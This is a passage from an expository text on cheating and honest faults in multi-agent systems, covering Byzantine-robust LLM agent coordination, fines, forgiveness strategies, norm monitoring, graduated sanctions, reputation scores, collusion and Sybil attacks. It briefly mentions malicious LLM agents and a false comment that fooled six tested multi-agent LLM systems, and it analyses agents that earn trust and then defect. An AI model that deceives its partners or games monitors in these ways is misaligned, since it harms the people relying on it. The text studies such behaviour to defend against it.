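A cheat would have good reason to do that. The agents in both experiments had no interest in which number was chosen, so none of them was rational in the sense of the BAR model. If they were instead setting a price, and the honest proposals ran from 20 to 30, a seller who wanted a high price could propose 29 every time. The filter may well keep this number, and the group may agree quickly on a price that favours the seller, so agreement does not show that nobody has cheated.

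Most joint tasks require more than agreement on a number, and there is no obvious way to discard the highest and lowest of several plans. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to questions with verifiable answers. Each agent rates its confidence in the answers it receives, uses those ratings to filter them, and then refines its own answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) addresses the delays that arise when agents take turns leading and several malicious leaders follow one another. In Jo's system, some agents answer at the same time and others score the answers independently. The system then selects the best answer using a method that limits the influence of dishonest scores.

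Both methods rely on agents to recognise a bad answer. A faulty agent can exploit this, for example with the kind of false comment that fooled all six systems tested by Huang, Zhou and colleagues.

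## Punishing deviations when some are accidents

A protocol like BAR-B's removes many opportunities to cheat, but the grid still needs a rule for dealing with workers caught returning wrong results. The earlier condition for deterrence, that the expected fine must exceed the gain from cheating, assumed that only cheats get caught. Honest workers also make mistakes, so the checks will catch some of them too.

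### Fines that honest workers also pay

Suppose the grid checks a fraction *q* of jobs and fines the worker *s* for every wrong result it finds. A worker that fabricates a result saves *g* and expects to pay *qs*. An honest worker that errs with probability *e* expects to pay *qes*. Cheating is therefore unprofitable when

*q*(1 − *e*)*s* > *g*.

Suppose the grid checks a quarter of jobs, honest workers err in 5% of their jobs, and fabrication saves a worker 2. The fine must then exceed about 8.42 to deter fabrication, compared with 8 if honest workers never erred. An honest worker pays this fine about once in 80 jobs, which costs it an average of 0.11 per job, out of an average surplus of 2.75.

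With the smallest fine that deters cheating, an honest worker loses *eg*/(1 − *e*) per job on average, however many jobs the grid checks. Rarer checks concentrate this loss in fewer, larger fines. If the grid checks only 1% of jobs, the fine must exceed 210, and an honest worker pays it once in 2,000 jobs. Each fine cancels the surplus from about 77 jobs, and a member that cannot afford the risk may leave.

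The checks may also be wrong. If another worker rechecks the jobs and also errs in 5% of them, it will dispute some correct results. The minimum fine then rises only to about 8.9, but the average cost to an honest worker doubles to 0.22 per job.

A fine that deters sound workers from cheating may not deter faulty ones. If a defective chip spoils half of a worker's jobs, fabricating every result would save its owner 2 per job and raise the expected fine by only 0.125 × 8.42, or about 1.05. The owner would therefore gain by cheating despite the fine. A fine above 16 would prevent this, but sound workers would then lose 0.2 per job on average.

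### Exclusion and second chances

The grid could exclude workers instead of fining them. If it checks a quarter of jobs and excludes a worker at the first detected fault, a worker that fabricates every result lasts four jobs on average, and an honest worker lasts 80. The table shows what happens if the grid waits for a second or third fault.

| Faults before exclusion | Average jobs, constant cheat | Average jobs, honest worker | Cheats excluded within 20 jobs | Honest workers excluded within 20 jobs |
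|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80 | 99.7% | 22% |
| 2 | 8 | 160 | 97.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 12 | 240 | 90.9% | 0.2% |

A second chance doubles the average stay of both kinds of worker, but it helps honest workers far more in their first 20 jobs. It lets a constant cheat spoil four more jobs, so submitters lose 20. It also lets an honest worker do 80 more jobs, which produce a total surplus of 220, although the grid gains less if it could easily have replaced the worker.

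Even with a second chance, honest workers are eventually excluded for accidents unless old faults lapse. But a cheat can exploit this by fabricating results until the grid catches it, computing honestly until the fault lapses, and then fabricating again. As long as no accident gets the cheat excluded, this saves it about 0.33 per job if faults lapse after 20 clean jobs, but only 0.08 if they lapse after 100. However, an honest worker with one fault has a 22% chance of another within 20 jobs and a 72% chance within 100, so the longer period is also much harder on honest workers.

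All of these figures assume that an excluded worker cannot come back under a new name.

### Feuds between honest partners

Members can also punish each other directly by withholding cooperation. The best-known method is tit-for-tat, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits to Anatol Rapoport and which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. It works well when nobody makes mistakes, because members retaliate immediately after a defection and forgive as soon as the defector cooperates again.

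One accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other repeatedly. In the game that Smith and desJardins used, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the first defects by accident. In the next round, the second copies that defection while the first copies the second's cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If mistakes sometimes reverse the intended move, however rarely, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and each player's long-run average is 2.25.

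The grid would fare worse, because a worker may accidentally fail at a job it tries to compute but never accidentally computes one it refuses. If two members compute for each other, play tit-for-tat and each fail in 5% of jobs, they will both stop computing after about 30 rounds on average and never start again.

Several other strategies recover from mistakes:

- *Generous tit-for-tat* sometimes cooperates after a defection. If it forgives a third of defections, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before the feud ends.
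- *Tit-for-two-tats* retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake has no further effect.
- *Contrite tit-for-tat* accepts retaliation for its own mistakes. The partner retaliates once, the player at fault cooperates anyway, and both then go back to cooperating.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. After a mistake, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation together.

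The table gives approximate average payoffs when mistakes reverse 1% of moves, and then the payoffs against a player that always defects, ignoring mistakes.

| Strategy | Each player, if both use it | Against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous (forgives a third) | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrite | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
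| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

A cheat can exploit tit-for-two-tats, the strategy that looks best in the table, by defecting in every second round. The cheat then averages 4, more than it could get by cooperating, and its victim averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem if it doesn't forgive too often. A cheat gains 2 from a single defection, then loses 3 if its partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of defections the partner forgives. The cheat therefore gains on average by defecting if *f* is above one third.

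Contrite tit-for-tat seems to combine quick recovery with protection from exploitation, but both players must agree on who was at fault. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that the strategy requires public information about each player's standing. If one player mistakes the other's cooperation for a defection, it treats its own retaliation as justified, while the other treats that retaliation as an unprovoked defection. The paper proposes a strategy in which each player takes responsibility only for its own mistakes and does not have to judge its partner's behaviour. This still requires players to detect their own mistakes, which a worker with an undetected memory fault fails to do.

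Other work also favours mild retaliation. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021), two players can revise their moves until a deadline. Players using a "grim trigger" strategy, which never forgives, soon got stuck in a situation that was bad for both. The mildest of three forms of limited retaliation did best at error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, although all did worse as errors became more common. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) simulated players that take turns and whose strategies evolve. Cooperation was much less likely to take hold at higher error rates. In simulations for *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), some games lost efficiency when every strategy had to be slightly random, with at least about a 1% chance of making either move.

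These results treat departures from cooperation as accidents. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two suitably generous strategies always return to cooperation after an error, but notes that an apparent error may be deliberate. A partner that defects in a few extra rounds and pretends these were mistakes is using a slightly less cooperative strategy, and a generous player has to decide how many defections to accept as mistakes.

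### Paying members to monitor one another

Monitoring takes work, and each member would prefer that others did it. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) propose a mechanism that pays members to monitor without relying on fines, which an open system may be unable to collect. Their example is a website where agents post content under rules that forbid, for instance, copyrighted images.

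Posting costs one token. Before a post appears, the system asks for volunteers to check it and picks one at random. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the post and the monitor earns tokens. Otherwise the post appears and the monitor earns nothing. Monitoring lowers an agent's utility by a small amount, *α*, while posting raises it by 1. Because an agent without tokens cannot post, each agent volunteers whenever it has fewer than some threshold number of tokens.

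Alechina and colleagues first assume that all violations are accidental. A fixed share *b* of posts break the rules, and the agents who post them neither know this nor gain from it. A monitor that finds a bad post earns 1/*b* tokens, so each check earns one token on average, the same as the price of a post. If a fifth of posts are bad, finding one earns five tokens.

These payments could add so many tokens to the system that nobody would need to monitor, or remove so many that few agents could afford to post. The total stays constant because an agent that posts gives its token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the successful monitor.

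Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which a volunteer checks every post and no bad post appears. In this equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy. An agent that writes a bad post loses only the token and the benefit of posting.

In another equilibrium, however, nobody ever monitors. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the system announce the better equilibrium and ask agents to follow it. With *b* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.1, monitoring raises total welfare if the system loses more than 1.5 from each published violation.

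Complete enforcement is impossible if all violations are deliberate. Suppose a bad post is worth *κ* to its author, where *κ* is greater than 1. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would submit a bad post. Monitors would never earn anything, so they would claim to have checked posts without doing so. Agents would then go back to submitting bad posts.

The mechanism therefore has to tolerate some cheating. The system checks each post with probability 1 − 1/*κ*, and decides whether to check it only after an agent has submitted it. If a bad post is worth *κ* = 2, the system checks half of all posts, so a bad post earns 2 × 0.5 = 1 on average, the same as a good one, and agents are indifferent between the two. The designer chooses a tolerable share of bad submissions, for example 5%, and pays monitors 20 tokens for finding one. If the share rises to 10%, the system checks 75% of posts,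 which makes bad posts less profitable than good ones. If the share falls to 4%, the system checks only 37.5%, and bad posts become more profitable. At the target share, about half of the bad submissions get through.

Alechina and colleagues analyse deliberate and accidental violations separately, but a mixture may be easier to police than cheating alone. The impossibility argument depends on monitors having nothing to find once cheating stops. If a steady share of posts are bad by accident, monitors can keep earning tokens by finding them. They would then catch deliberate violations too, so nobody would gain by cheating.

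The model assumes that a monitor always recognises a violation and can provide evidence that others can check almost instantly. Alechina and colleagues say they could easily allow for monitors that miss some violations. Suppose a check detects a violation only 80% of the time. If a fifth of posts contain accidental violations, the reward has to rise from 5 tokens to 6.25, and 4% of posts contain violations but still appear. If violations are deliberate and worth 2, the system has to check 62.5% of posts instead of 50%. But if a violation is worth 10, cheating is still worth 2 on average even when every post is checked, so more checks cannot make up for monitors that miss too many violations.

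Agents may join or leave at any time, but new ones start without tokens, so an agent that has spent its tokens gains nothing by rejoining under another name. Alechina and colleagues also argue that no coalition can gain by lying about who has how many tokens, because the system stops if the agents' records disagree. But this allows a single malicious agent to shut the system down by lying, so the record-keeping would also need a Byzantine agreement protocol.

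In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled quickly and stayed close to what the theory predicts. The simulated agents always volunteered when they had fewer than five tokens, so the simulations tested the token economy but not whether real agents would choose to monitor. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) mentions a practical obstacle to such schemes: the agents' programmers have to implement the monitoring themselves.

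### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared resources such as water. One principle she drew from them was that people who break the rules should face graduated sanctions. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, these sanctions depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

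Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, translated six of Ostrom's eight principles into formal logic and tested them in a simulation. A hundred members and twenty outsiders drew on a common pool. Half of the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members accidentally took more or less than they intended. A monitor inspected a tenth of the members at each step and always correctly reported what they had taken.

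Under graduated sanctions, a member lost access to the pool for 5 steps after its first reported offence, 10 after the second and 15 after the third. Any further offence led to exclusion. In some runs, members could also appeal, and succeeded if the monitor had not reported them in the previous 30 steps. The table gives the total resources agents took over the life of the system, averaged over 100 runs of at most 500 steps.

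| Rules in force | Resources taken (thousands) |
|---|---|
| No monitoring of members | 765 |
| Exclusion at the first reported offence | 1,000 |
| Graduated sanctions | 1,537 |
| Graduated sanctions and appeals | 1,581 |
| Theoretical maximum | 2,002 |

Excluding members at their first offence usually kept the pool from running out, but it removed far more than 50 members because it also punished accidents. Graduated sanctions kept many more members, and the pool never ran out. Appeals prevented some unfair sanctions, but they also let off some members that had taken too much on purpose, and a few pools ran out early.

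The appeal rule does not depend on intent. Every member's first report meets the condition, even if the member takes too much at every step. But such a member would then have only about a 4% chance of going another 30 steps without a report, while a member that had made a rare mistake would probably do so.

Pitt and colleagues programmed sanctioned members to reconsider their behaviour, which favours any system that lets them return. The comparison therefore shows that graduated sanctions work well if offenders can reform, but it does not show that offenders will reform. Their measure also counts resources that members took dishonestly. In separate runs in which all members complied, inspecting a tenth of them at each step consumed so much that the total fell from 1,987 thousand to 405 thousand.

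*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* (Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues) studied groups that need the members they punish. In its simulated game, 90 agents had to fight through 60 levels. Agents that broke an agreement to fight or defend could lose access to new weapons, shields and potions for some number of levels. When newly elected leaders kept their predecessors' sanctions in force, the best fixed length was four levels. Without exclusion, unreliable agents wasted equipment. Exclusions of seven levels or more left too few agents with the equipment to survive.

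Sanctions that grew by one level with each offence did not have this second problem. The groups' results improved until the maximum length reached five levels and then stayed about the same, because offenders had access to equipment between punishments. Blackledge and colleagues call graduated sanctions optimal, but they also report that all their methods were equally effective at the best length. With graduated sanctions, though, a designer doesn't need to know that length in advance. Another method shortened exclusions for agents in poor health and lengthened them for those in good health. It did better than fixed exclusions when the initial length was short.

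### Forgiveness and amends

Graduated sanctions depend mainly on how often an agent offends. Vasalou and Pitt (2005), in *Reinventing Forgiveness*, propose a richer model for online communities, where a reputation score normally records an offence without any way to make up for it. The victim starts with a negative attitude to the offender, and four considerations may change it:

- the offence itself, including its severity, the offender's record and whether it seemed intentional;
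- any apology or repair;
- the past relationship between the two;
- the victim's empathy for the offender.

The judgement of the offence matters most in deciding whether to forgive. A sincere apology may be enough after a minor offence but not after a serious one. For example, a student hands in a team assignment two days late because of exams. The delay is serious, but it is his first and he had little choice, so his teammates forgive him and he does extra work on the next assignment. Vasalou and Pitt cite psychological research in which people punished for acts they had barely intended became angry and less compliant, while forgiveness often led offenders to make amends. They also warn that forgiveness can encourage offenders who take no responsibility.

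The 2005 paper proposed the model without testing it. In a later experiment, described in Vasalou's thesis, *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas*, a system that gave victims reasons to forgive restored their trust in the offender. The participants were human, and a program that computes jobs has no obvious counterpart to shame or empathy. But the grid can record the severity of an offence, the offender's past conduct and any repair.

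Repair is probably the most useful of these for the grid. *When Talk Is Not Cheap* describes an experiment in which apologies and simple explanations helped to restore cooperation, but substantive amends helped significantly more. An apology takes an agent almost no effort, so it does little to separate cheats from honest workers. If a worker with a detected fault has to compute five extra jobs correctly, this costs it 10, which is more than the minimum fine of 8.42 and so still deters cheating. The grid also receives results worth 25. Recomputing only the spoiled job would not be enough, because a worker that always cheated would still save an average of 1.5 per job.

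### Whether sanctions should depend on intent

Under strict liability, the grid would fine a worker for every wrong result it detects, whatever the reason. The alternative is to investigate each case and fine only workers who meant to cheat. This sounds fairer, but investigations are expensive and sometimes reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose an investigation correctly identifies 80% of cheats and 80% of honest mistakes. The minimum fine rises from 8.42 to 10.13 because some cheats now escape. Honest workers still do better, because they are fined for only a fifth of their mistakes, and their average loss falls from 0.11 to 0.03 per job. But if the fine deters all cheating, every investigation concerns an honest mistake, and there is one for every 80 jobs. Investigations then leave honest workers better off only if each costs less than about 6.4, or roughly three recomputed jobs. The case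 for strict liability is even stronger if the grid returns the fines to its members, because a fine then only moves money while an investigation uses up resources. The Hugging Face attack suggests that a serious attempt to establish motives can be expensive.

Strict liability also gives owners a reason to prevent accidents, which they would not have if the grid fined only deliberate cheating. If better memory would reduce a worker's error rate from 5% to 1%, then with a quarter of jobs checked and a fine of 8.42, it would save the owner 0.084 per job in expected fines. Submitters would gain 0.2 per job, so some owners will not buy memory that would benefit the grid as a whole. A fine of 20 would make the owner's expected loss from an error equal to the submitter's loss of 5.

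These arguments are weaker where the owner can't prevent the error. If a worker has misread the protocol, a first warning that explains the rule may work better than a fine. Strict liability is also hard to defend when the penalty is permanent exclusion, because an honest worker can recover from a fine of 8.42 but not from losing its membership.

In BAR-B, a member that reports a failed disk can recover by using one of its few spare identities, without having to prove that the failure was genuine. A member that keeps falsely reporting failures soon runs out of spare identities.

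## Reputation and identity where anyone may join

BAR-B can limit extra identities because an authority controls who joins. A grid that anyone may join has no such authority, and submitters often have to choose between workers they have never dealt with. They can ask other members how each worker has behaved and combine the answers into a reputation, which is an estimate of how that worker will behave in future.

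### How a score is formed

Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed one of the simplest rules in *The Beta Reputation System*. A worker with *g* reports of good results and *b* reports of bad ones gets the score

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

The rule starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. The score is the expected success rate given the reports received so far. A newcomer with no reports scores 0.5. Eight good results and two bad ones give 9/12 = 0.75, while eighty good and twenty bad give 81/102 ≈ 0.79, because the starting assumption matters less as reports accumulate.

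The worker with eight good results scores 0.75 whether it fabricated the other two or had a faulty chip. Combining the two causes does no harm if the submitter wants another job of the same kind done under the same checks. A trust protocol for volunteer computing grids by Domingues (2007) combines them by updating reputations with a method that detects both sabotage and errors from faulty hardware.

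The score misleads when the next job is different. Suppose eight of the ten jobs were small and two were large, and the worker fabricated the two large results because that saved the most computing. It will probably fabricate the next large result too, whereas a chip that spoils a fifth of all jobs at random would get that job right four times out of five. Scoring small and large jobs separately would reveal the difference, since the cheating worker would score 0.9 on small jobs and 0.25 on large ones, but each score would rest on fewer reports.

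A combined score also adjusts slowly after a repair. If the owner replaces the faulty chip, the two old failures are irrelevant to the new chip, but the worker still needs 18 correct results in a row to raise its score from 0.75 to 0.9.

### The Trusted Desktop Grid

In *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, Kantert (2018) tested reputation in simulations of the Trusted Desktop Grid, an open system whose agents run computing jobs for one another. Each agent splits its jobs into independent pieces and hands them out. An agent's speed-up is the time it would need to do the work alone divided by the time it takes with help. If this falls below 1, the agent is better off working alone and leaves.

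The simulations use a few standard types of agent. Edenhofer, Stifter and colleagues add the sloppy agent in *Comparison of Surveillance Strategies to Identify Undesirable Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems*.

| Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | Works for agents with good reputations, but may refuse when its queue is full |
| Altruistic | Accepts every job from anyone |
| Free rider | Submits jobs and refuses to do any |
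| Egoist | Accepts jobs and returns fake results |
| Cunning | Works well until its reputation is good, then behaves like a free rider or an egoist for a time |
| Sloppy | Accepts only a certain share of the jobs it is offered |

The types describe what agents do, and several of these behaviours could have innocent causes. A broken machine may return wrong results as regularly as an egoist, and an overloaded one may refuse as many jobs as a sloppy agent. Altruistic agents cause a different problem by continuing to work for known attackers.

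After each interaction, agents rate their partners between −1 and 1. Doing the work earns a good rating, and refusing or cancelling it earns a bad one. If the score were a plain average of these ratings, an agent that wants to protect its score would turn down useful jobs that earn only moderate praise. For example, three ratings of 0.5 would lower an average based on three ratings of 1 to 0.75. Kantert instead adds up the positive ratings, *P*, and the absolute values of the negative ones, *N*, lets both totals fade with time, and calculates (*P* − *N*)/(*P* + *N*), so a good rating never lowers the score.

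Agents with good reputations come to work mostly for one another. Kantert calls such a group an implicit trust community. It needs no leader, but every agent has to identify each attacker for itself, which is slow when many attackers arrive together. Agents can also found an explicit community, but only once they trust one another. They elect a manager, promise to work for all the other members and save effort by no longer computing jobs twice. The manager expels members that break the promise. Explicit communities resist outside attacks well.

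### Whom the manager should watch

A manager can watch only some members at a time. Edenhofer and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which members to watch: at random, in rotation, by a lottery that picks nobody twice until everyone has had a turn, by the number of accusations against each member, and by low reputation. Each simulation had 70 altruistic agents and 30 sloppy ones. In most runs, the manager expelled a member at its third observed offence if the first two had not lapsed.

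The random, rotating and lottery methods performed almost identically, and all expelled more sloppy agents when the manager watched 30% of members instead of 10%. A manager guided by reputation did nearly as well at 10% as at 30%, but its results eventually dropped at 2%. When offences lapsed after 250 ticks, the simulation's unit of time, the manager expelled almost nobody because the first offence had lapsed before it saw the third. Extending the period beyond about 5,000 ticks brought little benefit.

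Reputation had a clear advantage over accusations when there were several communities. An expelled agent could join another community, whose manager did not know about the old accusations but could still see the agent's reputation.

The 70 altruistic agents never refused a job, so no manager could expel an honest worker for having a full queue. The comparison therefore measures how quickly each method removes unreliable members, but not how many reliable ones it would remove by mistake.

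### When distrust spreads

Reputation can itself make a system fail. *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems Using Norms* (Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a trust breakdown that occurs when many free riders join at once. The other agents soon notice that the newcomers do no work, so they refuse the newcomers' jobs. But the free riders keep submitting jobs and give a bad rating to every agent that refuses. The reputations of honest agents fall until nobody can tell them from free riders, so honest agents refuse one another's jobs too, which leads to more bad ratings.

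Eventually, every agent works alone. Recovery usually takes a long time according to the 2015 paper, but Kantert later wrote that such systems usually do not recover at all. Overload can stop cooperation in a similar way even when no agent cheats, because agents with full queues also turn down jobs. An agent accused of refusing work while overloaded can defend itself by naming the submitters it is working for.

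No agent can recognise a trust breakdown from its own dealings, so Kantert has the agents elect a norm manager that monitors the whole system. The manager collects the ratings and records of who works for whom, and looks for groups of agents that behave alike. It cannot give orders, but it can change the norms, which determine how much reputation an agent gains or loses for an action. After a breakdown, it lets agents work only for partners they trust and refuse other jobs without getting bad ratings or losing reputation. Kantert reports that the Trusted Desktop Grid recovered in this way from breakdowns caused by large groups of free riders.

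### Cunning agents and strict norms

Kantert measured the norm manager's effect on 100 adaptive agents facing 50 cunning ones, in 100 runs of 300,000 ticks for each condition. The adaptive agents' average speed-up was 11.74 without attackers and 5.29 with cunning agents present. The cunning agents did almost as well, at 5.23, while working much less.

In a third set of runs, the norm manager changed the norm at tick 100,000 to let agents refuse jobs from inconsistent partners without penalty. The adaptive agents' average rose to 6.75 and the cunning agents' fell to 2.49. Both averages include the first third of each run, before the change. By the end, the cunning agents' speed-up was below 1, so they had no reason to stay. In the one run shown in detail, the adaptive agents recovered to about 7, far short of 11.74.

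The manager found the cunning agents in every run, at about tick 25,000 on average, but Kantert delayed the new norm to make the runs comparable. *Detecting and Isolating Inconsistently Behaving Agents using an Intelligent Control Loop* (Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2015) also reports a low error rate in identifying and isolating such agents.

Honest agents with faulty machines might fare worse. The norm measures consistency by how much an agent's ratings vary, where 1 means no variation, and lets others refuse the agent's jobs if it scores below 0.8. In the simulation, adaptive agents scored 0.9999 and cunning ones 0.06. If consistency and reputation are calculated from the same ratings, Kantert's formula makes consistency the square of reputation. A worker with 5% bad ratings, all as strong as its good ones, would then have a reputation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and a consistency of 0.81,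 just above the threshold. At 6%, its consistency would be 0.77 and others could refuse its jobs. A worker whose chip spoils half its jobs would have a consistency of 0, lower than the cunning agents' score. The norm separated the two groups so cleanly because the adaptive agents hardly ever received a bad rating.

The norm manager can also let agents refuse newcomers without penalty. To measure the effect, Kantert added 100 agents of one type to a system of 200 adaptive agents and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of ticks until honest newcomers were integrated or attackers isolated. (The published table seems to swap two column labels, so the figures here follow the text.)

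| Newcomers | System load | Usual norm | Strict norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, until integrated | Low | 6,837 | 18,375 |
| Adaptive, until integrated | Normal | 6,722 | 8,946 |
| Free riders, until isolated | Low | Not isolated by 145,000 | 8,038 |
| Free riders, until isolated | Normal | 8,842 | 1,931 |
| Egoists, until isolated | Low | 41,178 | 1,600 |
| Egoists, until isolated | Normal | 3,034 | 1,609 |

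Under the strict norm, the system isolated egoists after a single job, which takes 1,600 ticks. But honest newcomers waited 33% longer to be integrated under normal load and 169% longer under low load. Kantert therefore recommends the strict norm only during an attack or when the system is already in trouble.

### What reputation costs, and when random choice does better

Kantert also compared the Trusted Desktop Grid with BURP, a volunteer system for rendering animated films. BURP sends each frame to two random workers and, if the results differ, discards both results and tries two other workers. The Trusted Desktop Grid uses reputation to choose the workers and to decide how many should compute each frame. In this test, 100 workers rendered 30 films of 1,000 frames.

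| Workers returning wrong frames | BURP, frames per second | Trusted Desktop Grid, frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 72.2 |
| 20%, each with different errors | 26.7 | 56.8 |
| 20%, all with the same errors | 27.9 | 56.4 |

The Trusted Desktop Grid accepted no wrong frames in any of these runs. It outperformed BURP in undisturbed runs because it computed fewer frames twice. Kantert concedes that BURP is not well optimised and expects that the norm manager would show a small overhead in such runs compared with a carefully tuned system.

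BURP did better than the Trusted Desktop Grid in two situations, one of which was when most workers were colluding attackers. When 40% of the workers colluded, the version of the Trusted Desktop Grid that could compute a frame up to five times gave honest workers an average reputation of 0.98 and attackers 0.08. When 60% colluded, honest workers had 0.24 and attackers 0.76, because the attackers outvoted the honest workers, whose correct frames then counted as errors. The system also accepted more wrong frames than BURP did.

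The other was an attack by workers that had first earned a good reputation. A fifth of the workers rendered correctly for 60 seconds and then began returning identical wrong frames. The share of correct frames in the Trusted Desktop Grid fell to about 85%, compared with an average of 96% for BURP. The Grid took 1,400 seconds to recover fully, or 300 if at least two workers always computed each frame. When the attackers switched between good and bad work every 60 seconds, 80% to 85% of the Grid's frames were correct during the attacks, compared with 95% for BURP. BURP keeps no scores, so earlier good work gives an attacker no advantage. Kantert designed the switching attack as a worst case and suggests that a norm against inconsistent behaviour would counter it.

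A third test used a network of small sensors that pass one another's messages to a central device. Without an attack, about 99% of messages arrived with or without trust scores, though slightly fewer arrived with them. The scores took up about 1.6 of the 10 kilobytes of memory on each sensor. When some sensors began dropping messages, over 95% still arrived with trust scores, compared with 30% without. After the attack ended, the sensors kept using longer routes until the norm manager had them try the avoided sensors again. This would also help a sensor that had dropped messages because of a temporary fault.

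### False reports

A reputation is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. Ten false complaints would lower the score of a worker with eight good results and two bad ones from 0.75 to 0.41, which is below a newcomer's score. Ten false positive reports would raise the score of a worker with two good results and eight bad ones from 0.25 to 0.59.

Jurca and Faltings (2003), in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, proposed paying for a report only if it agrees with the next report about the same agent. The idea is that a submitter's own experience helps it predict what the next submitter will find, so if the others are honest, the submitter does best by reporting what it saw.

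The sizes of the payments matter. Suppose again that one worker in ten is a cheat that spoils half its jobs, and the rest err in 5%. After a bad result, the chance that the same worker's next result is also bad is 29%. With equal payments for every match, a submitter that received a bad result would do better to report a good one, since that matches 71% of the time. If the grid pays 5 for a matching bad report and 1 for a matching good one, the truth pays better in both cases:

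| What the submitter received | Expected payment for reporting "bad" | Expected payment for reporting "good" |
|---|---|---|
| A bad result | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| A good result | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Any payment between about 2.5 and 12.4 for a matching bad report would work here. To set the payment, the grid needs a rough estimate of how common cheats and errors are, but not the cause of any particular bad result.

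Such payments do not stop a malicious agent that will give up the money to ruin a rival. They also fail if the reporters collude. If everyone agrees to report "bad" every time, all the reports match and each earns 5. Jurca and Faltings later designed payments to resist collusion.

### Good behaviour as an investment

A worker with 98 good results and no bad ones scores 0.99 under the beta rule. It can then fabricate ten results in a row, and save 20, before its score drops below 0.9. A worker with a longer good record can fabricate more results before its score drops that far.

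The usual remedy is to give old reports less weight. Suppose each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth. A worker with a long, perfect record then has a score of 0.92, and a single bad result lowers it to 0.83. The worker needs 16 good results in a row to get back to 0.9. But an honest worker that errs in 5% of jobs completes 16 jobs without an error only 44% of the time, so it would spend more than half its time below 0.9. Discounting old reports quickly exposes a cheat sooner, but it also makes honest workers' scores depend heavily on their latest error.

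### Collusion and many names

Colluding agents can give one another good reports for work that nobody did. In a group of ten, an agent that gets ten such reports from each of the other nine can spoil fifty real jobs and still score 91/142, or 0.64. Kantert, Kauder and colleagues describe colluding attackers as a major challenge for trust in open grids. The norm manager searches for groups whose members rate one another highly, but honest trust communities show the same pattern, so the manager needs further evidence to tell them apart.

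With free entry, a colluder does not need partners, because it can register many identities itself, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose one of a hundred owners registers 25 names. That owner then has 25 of the 124 identities and a majority in about a tenth of all votes among three randomly chosen workers. False identities also weaken protection against accidents. If all 25 names belong to one machine, a submitter that sends copies of a job to several of them may believe it has independent backups and lose them all in one crash.

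In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named the problem of one participant posing as several, and argued that it is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. Members could try to test whether identities are separate by simultaneously giving each one a task that takes a whole machine. But a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass under ten names, and if the tests are not simultaneous, it can pass under any number of names, one after another.

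### Starting again under a new name

An agent can also use several names one after another. Under the beta rule, a worker with more bad results than good ones scores below the 0.5 given to a newcomer, so it gains by rejoining under a new name, and an excluded worker gains even more.

One defence is to trust newcomers less, but this also holds back honest newcomers. If the grid used (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 10) instead, a newcomer would score 0.1, and a worker would rarely improve its score by starting again. An honest newcomer would need 26 good results in a row to reach 0.75, compared with two under the ordinary rule.

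Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this trade-off in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. When participants can change names freely, nobody can distinguish a real newcomer from an old cheat, so newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have proved themselves. This penalises honest newcomers for what others did under discarded names, but Friedman and Resnick find that no other arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation.

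An entry fee shows how large the dues must be. Suppose the grid checks a quarter of jobs, excludes a worker at its first detected fault and lets anyone return for a fee. If honest workers err in 5% of jobs, the fee must exceed 8.42, the minimum fine calculated earlier, because it is in effect a fine paid in advance. Unlike a fine, it can be collected without pursuing an agent that has left. However, an honest newcomer needs the surplus from about three jobs to earn it back, so someone who wants only one forecast may never join. The grid could refund members who leave with a clean record, if members trust someone to hold the money.

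Friedman and Resnick also suggest identifiers that each person can obtain only once. A trusted authority could issue them using a cryptographic method that keeps it from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Members would keep their privacy but could not abandon a bad reputation by taking a new identifier.

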